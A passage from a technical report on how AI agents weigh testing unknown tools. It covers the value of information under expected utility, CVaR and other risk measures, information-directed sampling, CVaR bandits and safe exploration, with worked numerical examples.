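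Bakır studies a simple form of partial information, the answer to the question "will the outcome be above c?" He values it by its buying price, the most a decision maker would pay for it in advance. He proves that, for someone who would do nothing without the information, a cut-off closer to zero is worth at least as much as one further out on the same side. On the loss side, this is because every outcome below the more distant cut-off is also below the nearer one, and all outcomes below either are losses the decision maker would want to avoid.

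For a tool call, this favours asking "can this do any damage?" over "can this wipe the database?" Suppose running a tool gains 10 with probability 0.88, loses 50 with probability 0.06 and loses 100 with probability 0.06. The average is −0.2, so a risk-neutral agent declines to run it. For that agent, learning whether the loss will be 100 is worth 5.8 on average, and learning whether there will be any loss is worth 8.8. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, these values fall to 1.6 and 7.6. The first falls much further because an agent that has ruled out only the loss of 100 can still lose 50, and that loss is in the tail that CVaR averages.

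### Why free information cannot hurt an agent that maximises expected utility

None of the values so far is negative. I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 guarantees this for any free observation when the agent maximises expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out the proof, which needs one inequality. With x for the result of the observation, s for the true state and u(a, s) for the payoff of action a,

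Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, x) u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₓ Σₛ P(s, x) u(a, s)

On the left-hand side, the agent sees the result x before picking the best action for it, while on the right it must pick one action for all results. Each term on the left is therefore at least as large as the matching term on the right, and so is the sum. The left-hand sum is strictly larger if some result would make the agent choose differently.

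The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility before and after it looks.
- It revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows that it will.
- Looking costs nothing and does not change the events that decide whether an action succeeds.
- The observation shows exactly which one of several non-overlapping possibilities is true.

London and Mohseni (2025) list further conditions in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. The agent's prior probabilities must sum to 1 even over infinitely many cases. Its actions must not alter the probabilities of the states, a condition that often fails when other people are involved. They credit Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that other people's responses to someone gathering information can leave everyone worse off.

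Running the database command from July 2026 destroyed the data, which violated the assumption about looking. The last assumption can also fail. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a viewer who can read it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so the viewer is two-thirds confident that the number is even and pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. The bet loses. If the hand is at an even position, the viewer bets on odd and loses in the same way. Someone who doesn't look buys neither bet and keeps the 60 cents.

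The example works only if the viewer cannot tell which three positions the glance left open, because the middle one would reveal the answer. It also requires the viewer to put more than a quarter of their confidence on each neighbouring position. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can behave like this, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that nothing obvious rules it out. The agent in the example is risk-neutral, so the problem comes from the observation, not from risk aversion.

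### Wakker's argument

CVaR violates the first assumption because, for α below 1, it is not an expected utility. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that any such departure can lead to aversion to information. He starts from the independence condition, one of the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility. It requires that someone who prefers gamble B to gamble A also prefers "B if an event happens, otherwise C" to "A if the event happens, otherwise C", whatever C is. C is the same in both options, so it should not affect the choice.

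Wakker's argument then takes five steps.

1. An agent that violates the condition prefers B to A, yet prefers "A if the event happens, otherwise C" to "B if the event happens, otherwise C".
2. Someone offers to tell it, for free, whether the event happens before it has to choose.
3. If it accepts and the event happens, it faces a plain choice between A and B, and takes B. If the event does not happen, it gets C. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing "B, otherwise C".
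4. If it declines, it can choose "A, otherwise C".
5. It prefers the second of these prospects, so it declines the information.

Together with Good's theorem, this shows that an agent whose preferences are otherwise orderly never turns down free information if and only if it obeys independence. Wakker hoped that readers would take this as an argument for independence.

Wakker assumes that receiving the information does not change the agent in other ways, for example by frightening it or making the problem easier to analyse. He suggests that anyone who thinks such effects matter should include them in the payoffs. Referees asked whether he was also implicitly assuming that the agent agrees with its own later choices. Wakker replied that he assumes only that the agent can foresee them. Before looking, the agent might well want to commit itself to A, but it has no way to do so. He conceded that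 his defences could look circular, since he blames every apparent exception on a violated side condition.

### A cautious agent that refuses a free check

A small example shows the effect under CVaR at α = 0.5. A free check flags a tool half the time. An unflagged tool always gives +10, while a flagged tool gives +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

If the agent uses the tool without looking, it gains 10 with probability 0.85 and loses 10 with probability 0.15. The worst half of the outcomes averages (0.15 × (−10) + 0.35 × 10) / 0.5 = 4.

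If the agent looks and sees a flag, using the tool scores (0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = −2, so it refuses. Before it looks, the agent therefore expects +10 half the time and 0 the other half. The worst half of those outcomes is all zeros, so looking scores 0, compared with 4 for not looking. The free check has a value of −4, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 4 to avoid seeing the result. A risk-neutral agent would use the tool even if it were flagged, because a flagged tool still averages +4, so the check would be worth nothing to it.

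In Wakker's terms, A is using a flagged tool, B is the fallback and C is the +10 from an unflagged tool. The imaginary adversary from the previous section, who can at most double any probability at this level, makes the inconsistency easiest to see. Before the check, the adversary raises the chance of a loss from 15% to 30%. After a flag, the agent recalculates and lets the adversary double the probability again, which raises the chance of a loss from 30% to 60%. The tool is worth using only if that chance is below 50%.

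In the running example, free information can have negative value. Suppose α = 0.25 and the documentation exposes harm in four cases out of five. Without reading it, the agent chooses the fallback and scores 0. If it reads and finds nothing wrong, the chance of harm falls to 2.2% and outright use scores 10 − 2.39/0.25, or about +0.4, so it uses the tool. But evaluated before reading, the plan "read, then use the tool if nothing looks wrong" scores (0.02 × (−100) + 0.08 × 0 + 0.15 × 10) / 0.25 = −2. Because this is below 0, an agent that can foresee its own choice will refuse to read the documentation, even though reading it is harmless.

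Here a good sign would make the agent bolder than it wants to be, whereas in the flag case a bad sign would make it more timid. At this level the adversary can quadruple probabilities. When the agent scores the plan in advance, the adversary makes harm more likely and a clean page less likely, which raises the chance of harm behind a clean page to 11.8%. That is above the 9.1% at which the tool stops being worth using. After the page turns out clean, the adversary can only quadruple 2.2% to 8.7%, which is below the threshold, so the agent would use the tool. The agent refuses to read the page for α between about 0.24 and 0.30. Above this range it finds reading worthwhile, and below it the agent declines the tool whatever it reads.

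Both cases are failures of time consistency, because the plan the agent judges best today is not the one it judges best after seeing the result. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) describes the same fault in finance. A manager who applies one risk measure to total future costs may rate Z riskier than Y today, yet rate Y riskier than Z in every possible state tomorrow.

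### Three ways to repair the problem

An agent could commit to a plan before it looks. In the flag case it has four plans: always use the tool (which scores 4), never use it (0), use it only if unflagged (0), or use it only if flagged (−3). The agent commits to the first and gets 4, the same as without looking. In the documentation case it commits to the fallback and gets 0.

Binding works for any objective. Ahmed and Salow prove a principle they call Conditionality, which says that an agent does at least as well when it can make its action depend on the answer to a question. Its available plans still include those that ignore the answer, and adding options cannot lower the best score. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer. In their example, someone programs a computer to place one bet or another according to a fact the person never finds out. A software agent could do much the same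 with a script that runs the check and acts on the result, without returning control to the agent in between.

The agent can also keep to its plan by updating the level α after each result. It multiplies α by the factor by which the adversary changed that result's probability. In the documentation case, the adversary cuts the chance of a clean page from 92% to 68%, a factor of 0.74, so the level falls from 0.25 to about 0.18 and the agent declines the tool, as it planned. In the flag case, the adversary can double the probability of a flag, which makes it certain. The level then rises from 0.5 to 1, and the agent uses the flagged tool.

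Binding has two drawbacks. The owner may see in the log that the agent used a tool just after a check flagged it, and not accept that this was the cautious choice. The agent also has to plan everything in advance. Irving LaValle points out in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* (Sobel, 1989), a set of replies to Wakker, that without independence a decision maker can't cut a decision tree short and replace the later branches with a single score. Strictly, the plan for one tool call would have to include everything that might happen afterwards.

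Nested CVaR avoids this planning by applying CVaR one step at a time, starting from the last. The agent scores its best choice after each possible result, then takes the CVaR of those scores. Iancu and colleagues report that every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form. An agent using nested CVaR never departs from its plan, but it may still refuse information. In the flag case, the score after the check is 10 without a flag and 0 with one, and their CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. Skipping the check involves only one step and still scores 4, so the agent declines the check.

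Under nested CVaR, the score of a gamble depends on when the agent learns things, even if what it learns doesn't change its actions. Always using the tool scores 4 if the agent learns nothing until the end, but −2 if it learns about the flag along the way, even though the payoffs and their probabilities are the same. Managers who spoke to Iancu and colleagues suspected that nested measures would be too conservative, because the caution compounds at each step.

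The compounding does not always work in that direction, as Iancu and colleagues show for risk measures in general. In the documentation case, the nested score of reading is about +0.3, while ordinary CVaR gives the same plan −2, so a nested agent reads the page. More generally, free information cannot hurt a nested agent that would otherwise choose a fallback worth exactly 0, because the agent can still take the 0 after every result and no branch scores below 0. Information can hurt the agent only when it would otherwise use the tool.

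The entropic measure solves both problems, provided λ stays fixed. Averaging exp(−λZ) after each result, and then averaging across results, gives the same number as averaging over all outcomes at once, so scoring step by step gives the same answer as scoring the whole plan. Because the measure comes from expected utility, Good's theorem applies. In the flag case, an agent with λ below about 0.085 would use the tool even after a flag, so the check is worth nothing to it. An agent with λ = 0.1 would refuse a flagged tool. For that agent, checking scores 3.8 and not checking scores 3.3, so the check is worth about 0.5.

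| Objective | Flag check: don't look | Flag check: look | Documentation: don't read | Documentation: read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7.0 |
| CVaR, recalculated after the result | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| CVaR, bound to a plan | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nested CVaR | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

The CVaR rows use α = 0.5 for the flag check and α = 0.25 for the documentation.

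*Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) defines a version of the entropic measure whose parameter can depend on what the decision maker knows at the time. If an agent becomes more cautious after bad news, the value of information can fall below zero. Suppose λ is 0.05 before the check and rises to 0.1 after a flag. At λ = 0.05, skipping the check scores 5.4. The agent foresees that it would refuse the tool after a flag, so running the check scores only 4.4, and the agent skips it.

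Exponential utility also makes an agent very cautious about large stakes. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist Matthew Rabin's result that people who maximise expected utility, are risk-averse about money, and always turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000, however much they could win. An entropic agent turns down the small bet once λ reaches about 0.0009 per dollar, and at that level no prize makes up for the loss of $1,000. A CVaR agent with α = 0.95 also turns down the small bet, but accepts the large one if the prize is above about $1,111. A designer who chooses the entropic measure so that the agent never refuses information has to accept this caution.

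### When the problem does not arise

Perfect information never has negative value under a much wider range of objectives. Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, proved this for anyone whose preferences satisfy a weak dominance axiom, even if they violate independence. For CVaR, monotonicity is enough to guarantee it. A perfectly informed agent gets the best available payoff in every state, so no uninformed plan can score higher.

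In the flag case, a check that revealed the actual outcome would let the agent avoid every loss. It would end with +10 in 85% of cases and 0 in the rest, which scores 7 at α = 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth +3 here, while the cruder flag is worth −4. The result offers limited reassurance about testing tools, because a test call usually leaves some doubt.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel questioned a different part of the argument. Wakker uses one event to settle both prospects the agent is choosing between. Sobel gave each prospect its own event, such as the roll of a separate die. The agent can then look at both results and choose whichever prospect has turned out well, so an agent that violates independence may still welcome the information. Wakker replied that he had claimed only that there is some situation in which such an agent declines information, and Sobel had allowed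 for that reading.

Sobel's point applies when an agent can choose between tools. Suppose two tools do the same job, and each has its own independent check like the one above. Without checking, the agent uses either tool and scores 4. If it runs both checks, it finds at least one unflagged tool 75% of the time and gains 10; otherwise it falls back and gains 0. At α = 0.5 this scores (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.5 = 5, so the agent is willing to check both tools even though it refused to check when there was only one.

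### Is it irrational to turn information down?

Some philosophers regard a refusal of free information as a sign that something has gone wrong, while others accept it as a consequence of reasonable caution. Much of this debate concerns Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains that this measure values a plan at its worst possible payoff plus each successive improvement multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(q) = q, the result is the ordinary average. If r(q) is smaller than q, as in the usual example r(q) = q², improvements count for less and bad outcomes for more.

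CVaR has the same structure. Its r is zero until q exceeds 1 − α, then rises in a straight line to 1. For the test that never misses, the worst payoff is −20, and the probability of getting 30 more than that is 0.9. At α = 0.5 this probability gets a weight of 0.8, so the score is again −20 + 0.8 × 30 = 4. Buchak's theory requires r to rise throughout, so CVaR falls just outside it, but the two treat information the same way. In the flag case, an agent with r(q) = q² scores 4.45 without looking and 2.5 if it looks.

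The preferences the theory is meant to defend come from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In Campbell-Moore and Salow's version, a lottery has 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the risky one, although the change affects both options equally. An agent with r(q) = q² scores the safe option at 1,000 and the risky one at about 990. If it learns that its ticket is among the first 11, it scores the risky option at about 1,653 and switches. Since it prefers the safe option now, it would rather not learn whether its ticket is among those 11.

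The philosopher Rachael Briggs extended this point by adding a small bonus for accepting the information. An agent that foresees its own switch still declines the information and ends up with the safe option, although it could have accepted the information and the bonus and then chosen the safe option anyway. Briggs concludes that the agent has picked a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another available plan.

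Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that the better plan was never available to the agent, because it cannot choose at any single moment both to take the information and to stick with the safe option afterwards. Its present and later selves are like two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do. The outcome may be bad for both without either being irrational. If the agent can instead settle on a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, the better plan is available and the agent will choose it. Buchak argues that the charge of irrationality fails in both cases.

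Ahmed and Salow discuss a related worry that a bookmaker could charge such an agent for withholding information. Defenders answer that nobody is likely to know the agent's preferences well enough, and that the agent could avoid anyone who did. Ahmed and Salow do not take a side on whether rationality requires independence.

For people, the dispute depends on whether a person can commit their later self to a plan. But the designers of a software agent can decide whether it follows a fixed script or reconsiders after a check. If it follows a script, it can carry out the better plan and loses nothing by checking. If it reconsiders at each step, for example by reading each output before choosing its next command, CVaR can make it prefer not to check.

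Buchak also suggested that declining evidence might serve an agent's practical goals but still be a fault in its pursuit of the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails if her form of risk avoidance is rational. They score an agent's confidence in a claim by how close it comes to the truth, and choose the scoring rule so that the agent regards its own confidence as the best available. They prove that, for any smooth r that discounts improvements, some evidence lowers the risk-weighted expected accuracy of the agent that gathers it.

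Campbell-Moore and Salow give the example of an agent that is 65% confident of a claim and can make an observation that will move it to 70% or 60%. With r(q) = q² and one of the scoring rules they allow, where 0 is perfect accuracy, avoiding the evidence scores −0.455 and gathering it scores −0.470. The observation might move the agent away from the truth, and an agent that weights bad outcomes heavily can find that this risk outweighs the expected benefit. The difference is small, and the proof covers only evidence that shifts the agent's confidence slightly. They leave open whether to reject this kind of caution or to accept that avoiding evidence can be reasonable. Aversion to ambiguity, where the agent has no single probability for the harm, can also make free information unwelcome.

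## What does information-directed sampling recommend, and does it respect tail risk?

So far, the agent has valued a test by working out what it would do after every possible result. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for one tool and one decision, but there are too many cases to work through when the agent makes hundreds of decisions and each result affects all the later ones. Researchers therefore look for rules that consider only the next step but still do well over time. Russo and Van Roy (2014) proposed one such rule in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, which weighs what the agent expects to lose in a round against how much it expects to learn.

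### The information ratio

Information-directed sampling is meant for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one action from a fixed list and observes its reward. The agent's regret in a round is the reward of the best action minus the reward of the action it took. Its information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of its belief about which action is best. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. An even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, certainty has 0, and the 10% chance of harm in the running example has 0.469 bits.

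Information ratio = (expected regret)² / information gain

Information-directed sampling picks the action with the lowest ratio, or a random mixture of actions if the mixture's ratio is lower. An action that gives the agent no information has an infinite ratio, so the rule never picks that action alone while the agent is unsure which action is best.

Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that may show a customer any number of products and does best by showing them all. A rule that rewards all learning would keep showing worse selections to find out the customer's second and third favourites. Information-directed sampling shows everything from the start, because the ranking doesn't affect which action is best. Similarly, once an agent knows that it should not use a tool, it gains no information about the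 best action by finding out which files the tool would have deleted.

### Learning from an action that is never the best

The two most popular rules for bandit problems are Thompson sampling, which picks each action with probability equal to its chance of being the best, and upper-confidence-bound methods, which pick the action whose highest plausible payoff is largest. Neither picks an action that is certain not to be the best.

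Russo and Van Roy show how much regret this can cause. One of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the agent has no idea which is the good one. An extra action 0 gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good action. This is at most ½, so action 0 is never the best, but its reward reveals θ immediately. With K = 100, Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods try the ordinary actions one at a time and fail 49.5 times on average, for a total regret of 49.5. Information-directed sampling takes action 0 once, with a regret of about 0.97, and picks the right action from then on.

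A test call resembles action 0 in that it is never the best action in itself. If the tool is sound, the best action is to use it, and if the tool is harmful, the best action is the fallback. In the running example, Thompson sampling would therefore never test the unknown tool, but would use it outright with probability 0.9 and fall back with probability 0.1. An upper-confidence-bound method would also never test it, and would use it outright because a gain of 10 is still plausible.

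The value-of-information calculation can also miss useful tests if the agent looks only one result ahead. Suppose p = 0.5 and a free check catches one harmful tool in five. After one pass the chance of harm is still 44%, far above the 9.1% at which the tool becomes worth using, so a single check is worth nothing. But eleven passes in a row bring the chance down to 7.9%, provided the misses are independent. Information-directed sampling counts the 0.11 bits gained from the first check, while the "knowledge gradient" method assigns that check no value because it counts only an immediate improvement in the next decision. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations of ten actions with yes-or-no rewards, the knowledge gradient had an average regret of 51.0, compared with 18.0 for information-directed sampling.

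### Why the rule sometimes randomises

Russo and Van Roy use an example to show that any rule that depends only on current beliefs and never randomises can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose the agent knows that one action gives a reward half the time. A second gives a reward either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and the agent does not know which. If the rule ever picks the first action, the agent learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it picks that action forever. If the rule always picks the second action, it does so even after the evidence suggests that the first is better.

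Their rule avoids this by mixing, and it never needs to mix more than two actions. Let the fallback have regret F and teach nothing, and let an informative action have regret D. If the agent takes the informative action with probability q, the ratio is proportional to (F + q(D − F))² / q, which is lowest at

q = F / (D − F), or q = 1 if D is at most 2F.

Suppose the agent believes a tool is harmful with probability 0.9, with the running example's payoffs and one task per round. Falling back has an expected regret of 1, because there is a 10% chance of missing a gain of 10. A test that takes up a round has an expected regret of 19, which is the same missed gain plus an expected harm of 18. The agent therefore tests with probability 1/18 and otherwise falls back. Falling back doesn't change its belief, so it tests with the same probability in the next round and waits 18 rounds on average before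 it tests. After the test, it also takes 18 rounds for the expected gains, at 1 per round, to make up for the expected harm.

This is sensible for an agent that will face the task indefinitely and can absorb the harm. If the harm is irreversible, randomising only postpones it, because given enough rounds the agent will almost certainly test a tool that it believes is 90% likely to be harmful.

### The rule applied to the running example

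This example again uses p = 0.10, one task per round, and a test that takes up a round. The test always reveals whether the tool is sound, but it earns nothing, so if the tool is sound, the agent forgoes the gain of 10 from using it. Using the tool without testing it reveals this equally well, because the agent sees whether it did damage.

| Action | Regret if sound (90%) | Regret if harmful (10%) | Average regret | Information gain (bits) | Information ratio |
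|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | infinite |
| Test call | 10 | 20 | 11 | 0.469 | 258 |
| Outright use | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.469 | 213 |

Using the tool outright has the lowest ratio, and mixing in the fallback would raise it. Under this rule, the agent therefore uses the tool without testing it and accepts a 10% chance of losing 100.

The rule squares regret only after averaging it, so it adds no extra penalty for large losses. A 10% chance of a regret of 100 counts the same as a certain regret of 10, and so does a 0.1% chance of a regret of 10,000. The test has a higher average regret because it nearly always incurs some small regret.

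The recommendation is correct when judged by averages over many rounds. The agent learns the truth in the first round either way, so its total regret is 10 if it starts with outright use and 11 if it starts with a test. If only one round remains, the fallback is better than both outright use and a test, but information-directed sampling ignores how many rounds are left.

The recommendation also depends on small details. The test would have the lower ratio if p were above 11.1%, or if the test did less than 10 of harm. If the agent could test the tool and still do the task in the same round, as in the report's first calculations, testing would have a regret of 2 and a ratio of 8.5, and the rule would easily select it. A designer who describes the rounds carelessly can therefore get the wrong recommendation even without considering risk.

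### A version that looks at the tail

Suppose the agent replaces average regret with the mean of its worst 10% of regrets, which is CVaR at α = 0.10 applied to regret instead of payoffs. This tail regret is 20 for the test and 100 for outright use. The ratios become about 853 and 21,300, so the agent now tests. Even mild caution changes the order. For any α of 0.10 or more, the tail regret is 10/α for outright use and 10 + 1/α for the test, so the test is better whenever α is below 0.9.

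This variant is only an illustration, no theorem supports it, and it is less cautious than it looks. An agent that applies CVaR to its payoffs at the same level refuses this test. The variant accepts it because regret counts the gain missed by falling back as a loss of 10, and because the ratio rules out settling for an action that yields no information. If the test did 50 of harm instead of 20, the variant would run it with probability 25% in each round, and the probability of having tested within ten rounds would be 94%. Including the tail in the ratio changes how and when the agent explores, but the agent still explores, so one that must sometimes leave a tool alone for good needs a separate limit on harm.

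### What the regret bound promises

Russo and Van Roy prove that total regret over T rounds satisfies

expected total regret ≤ √(Ψ × B × T)

where Ψ is the average information ratio over those rounds and B is the entropy, at the start, of the agent's belief about the best action. The proof is short. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in each round is the square root of the ratio times the information gain. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of these square roots by the square root of (the sum of the ratios) × (the sum of the information gains). The gains cannot add up to more than B on average, because the agent cannot learn more about the best action than it did not know at the start.

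If payoffs vary by at most 1, some mixture of actions always has an information ratio of at most half the number of actions. Total regret over T rounds then grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

In the running example the bound is exact. The ratio is 213 in the first round and zero afterwards, so the bound is √(213 × 0.469) = 10, which equals the average regret of outright use. But the theorem limits only the average regret, not the regret of the worst run. Here the regret is 0 in 90% of runs and 100 in the other 10%.

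The published simulations suggest this matters even without disasters. The table compares information-directed sampling with Thompson sampling and Bayes UCB, an upper-confidence-bound method that takes its bounds from the agent's beliefs. Each figure comes from 2,000 runs. The 95th percentile is the regret that only the worst 5% of runs exceeded.

| Problem | Measure of regret | Information-directed | Thompson | Bayes UCB |
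|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions, yes-or-no rewards | Mean | 18.0 | 28.1 | 22.8 |
| | 95th percentile | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.0 |
| 10 actions, Gaussian rewards | Mean | 58.4 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| | 95th percentile | 158.1 | 126.5 | 116.7 |
| 30 actions, linear rewards | Mean | 29.2 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| | 95th percentile | 67.5 | 67.5 | 58.4 |

Information-directed sampling has the lowest mean regret of the three methods in every problem, but Bayes UCB has the lowest 95th-percentile regret. The Gaussian and linear rows use a faster version of information-directed sampling, which replaces information gain with a measure based on variance. None of these problems has an action that can ruin the agent. In a bad run, the agent probably took too long to find the best action or settled on the wrong one. An owner who cares about the worst 5% of runs would choose Bayes UCB here, although Bayes UCB would never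 make a test call in the running example.

### Noisy observations and a pessimistic regret

*Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) extends the method to problems in which some actions give noisier results than others. In one of its examples, every action comes in two versions with the same average payoff, one noisier than the other. Thompson sampling and the usual upper-confidence-bound methods don't distinguish between the two versions. Information-directed sampling takes the less noisy one, because it yields more information for the same regret. In a simulation with 30 actions of differing noise, one of the paper's variants of information-directed sampling had lower regret than the upper-confidence-bound methods, including one that gave noisy results less weight.

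Here the agent avoids noisy actions only because noise makes their results harder to interpret, though this can look like risk aversion. If a tool's output showed clearly what the tool had done, a wide spread of payoffs would not deter the agent.

Another part of their method comes closer to caution. The agent replaces prior probabilities with a range of plausible average payoffs for each action, chosen so that all the ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. It then uses the largest regret the ranges allow for each action, which is the highest plausible payoff of any action minus the lowest plausible payoff of that action. In the running example, as long as the ranges include both a sound and a harmful tool, this pessimistic regret is 110 for outright use, 30 for the test and 10 for the fallback. If the test and outright use are equally informative, the agent now prefers the test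 to outright use, and it mixes the test and the fallback in equal parts. This protection disappears if the ranges leave out the harmful case. They have to include a 10% chance of harm at δ = 0.05 but may not at δ = 0.2, and outright use would then appear to have no regret.

Kirschner and Krause also prove a stronger kind of bound, which limits total regret with probability at least 1 − δ instead of on average. For rules that randomise, the bound includes the term

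4S × ln( (8π²T² / 3δ) × (ln T + 1) )

where S is the largest regret possible in one round. With S = 100, δ = 0.01 and a single round, this term alone is about 3,150, so the bound cannot exclude a loss of 100. Over thousands of rounds the term becomes small compared with the rest, which is why it does little harm in ordinary bandit problems. The bound also measures regret by each action's average payoff. If a tool wipes a database on one call in a thousand, the wipe enters the calculation only as a thousandth of its cost per call.

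### CVaR bandits

In a CVaR bandit, the best action is the one with the highest CVaR, and the agent's regret is the shortfall in CVaR from choosing a different one. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) adapts Thompson sampling to this objective for bounded payoffs. It proves that the method's regret matches the lowest any method can achieve as the number of rounds grows without limit, and tests the method on a simulated farming problem. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) covers Gaussian payoffs with a limit on risk. In its simulations, Thompson sampling had lower regret than upper-confidence-bound methods and was better at detecting when no action met the limit, which an agent choosing among unfamiliar tools would also need to do.

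These methods apply CVaR to chance in the world, but the danger from an unknown tool comes from the agent not knowing whether the tool is harmful. In the running example, a sound tool always pays 10, so its CVaR is 10 at every level, and a harmful tool's CVaR is −100. Thompson sampling draws one possible version of the tool from the agent's beliefs and acts as if that version were the truth. Nine times out of ten it draws the sound version, which has no bad outcomes, and uses the tool outright. The agent therefore takes the same gamble at any α as it would under ordinary Thompson sampling.

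CVaR bandits suit actions that the agent can keep repeating even if some attempts turn out badly. At α = 0.05, only about one result in twenty falls in the tail, so the agent sees about ten tail outcomes in 200 trials. The bandits' guarantees concern regret accumulated over many rounds and assume the agent survives them, so they don't help an agent that destroys a database on its first call.

*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses a CVaR bandit inside Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plans by simulating many possible futures. The bandit scores each action by the CVaR of a payoff distribution drawn from its beliefs, plus a bonus of C × t^(1/4) / √n, where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and C is a constant. The bonus for an untried action keeps growing until the search tries it, however dangerous the action may be. This is harmless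 in a simulation, but on a live system the same bonus would eventually make the agent try every available action.

### Exploring only where it is safe

A different approach forbids the agent to take any action it cannot show to be safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, developed it for problems such as tuning a robot's controller, where nearby settings behave alike. They model safety with a Gaussian process, which predicts how an untried setting will behave from the settings already tried and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The method works as follows:

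1. Start from a setting known to be safe.
2. Count another setting as safe only if it stays above the safety threshold even at the pessimistic end of its margin of error.
3. Among the safe settings, test the one that gives the most information about whether some other setting is safe.
4. Update the predictions and repeat.

The agent uses information gain only to choose among safe tests. Information-directed sampling would also accept a dangerous test if the agent could learn enough from it.

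This ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test the method runs is safe, which is the kind of guarantee an agent needs against irreversible harm. At δ = 0.05, the chance of any unsafe test is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. The guarantee limits how likely harm is but not how bad it can be, and the same is true of the risk measure that caps the probability of loss.

In the running example, a 5% limit on the chance of harm rules out testing the tool at the start, when that chance is 10%. But the agent can read the documentation first. Under the earlier assumptions about the documentation, a clean page lowers the chance of harm to 2.2% (2% over the whole plan), so the agent can then call the tool within the limit.

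The agent needs a safe starting point, which the fallback or the documentation can provide, and it needs safety to vary smoothly from one setting to the next. Software often breaks the second condition. In the July 2026 case, the same database command was harmless with a disposable database's address but destroyed everything with the live database's address. The agent could not have learned about this difference from a series of safe calls with disposable addresses.

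The experiments also lack the theorem's full guarantee, which requires a measure of how irregular the safety function is. Because that measure is hard to estimate, Bottero and colleagues followed common practice and used a fixed margin of two standard deviations, which protects each test separately but not the run as a whole. On 100 simulated functions with 100 tests each, between 0.01% and 0.05% of tests were unsafe, depending on the method, which is one to five unsafe tests across all 100 runs. If one unsafe test ends the project, up to one run in twenty would have ended that way.

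*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) added the search for the best setting. At each step, the agent compares the most it could learn about which settings are safe with the most it could learn about the best payoff, and runs the test from which it could learn more. It needs both aims because an agent that looks only for the best payoff may never test near the edge of the safe region, and so may never discover a better setting just beyond it.

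Under the method's assumptions, the agent eventually learns the best payoff it can reach by safe steps, to whatever precision its designer chooses. It will not find a better payoff if every route there includes a test it cannot show to be safe. The agent may therefore reject an unknown tool forever, even if the tool is sound and very useful, because it cannot safely learn enough about it.

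## How should an agent plan when a test may end its chance to learn?

An agent using the rules in the last section picks one action at a time. An agent that plans a whole sequence can also consider how each test affects the later ones. A pass may justify a second test, while a disaster may end the project and any further chance to learn.

### Making the agent's belief part of the state

A Markov decision process, a standard model for planning, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards along the way. An agent facing an unknown tool does not know those probabilities. A Bayes-adaptive decision process solves this by adding the agent's belief to the state, so "task open, 10% chance of harm" and "task open, 2.2% chance of harm" are different states. The agent can then calculate the probability that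 a test call moves it from one such state to another by averaging over the versions of the tool it considers possible.

In the running example, the imperfect test leads to the 2.2% state with probability 0.92. With probability 0.08, it causes a loss of 20 and leads to a state where the agent knows the tool is harmful. The first state is worth 7.6 and the second 0, so the test is worth 0.92 × 7.6 − 0.08 × 20 = 5.4, as before. The planner needs no separate bonus for information, because the calculation already includes the better choices the agent makes later.

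The same calculation covers repeated tests. If the test's misses are independent, testing again after a pass raises the average from 5.4 to 6.68, and a third test raises it to 6.94. If every miss has the same cause, such as an empty test folder, repeating the test adds nothing. The agent's model has to include the possibility of a shared cause, or the agent will become more confident with each meaningless pass.

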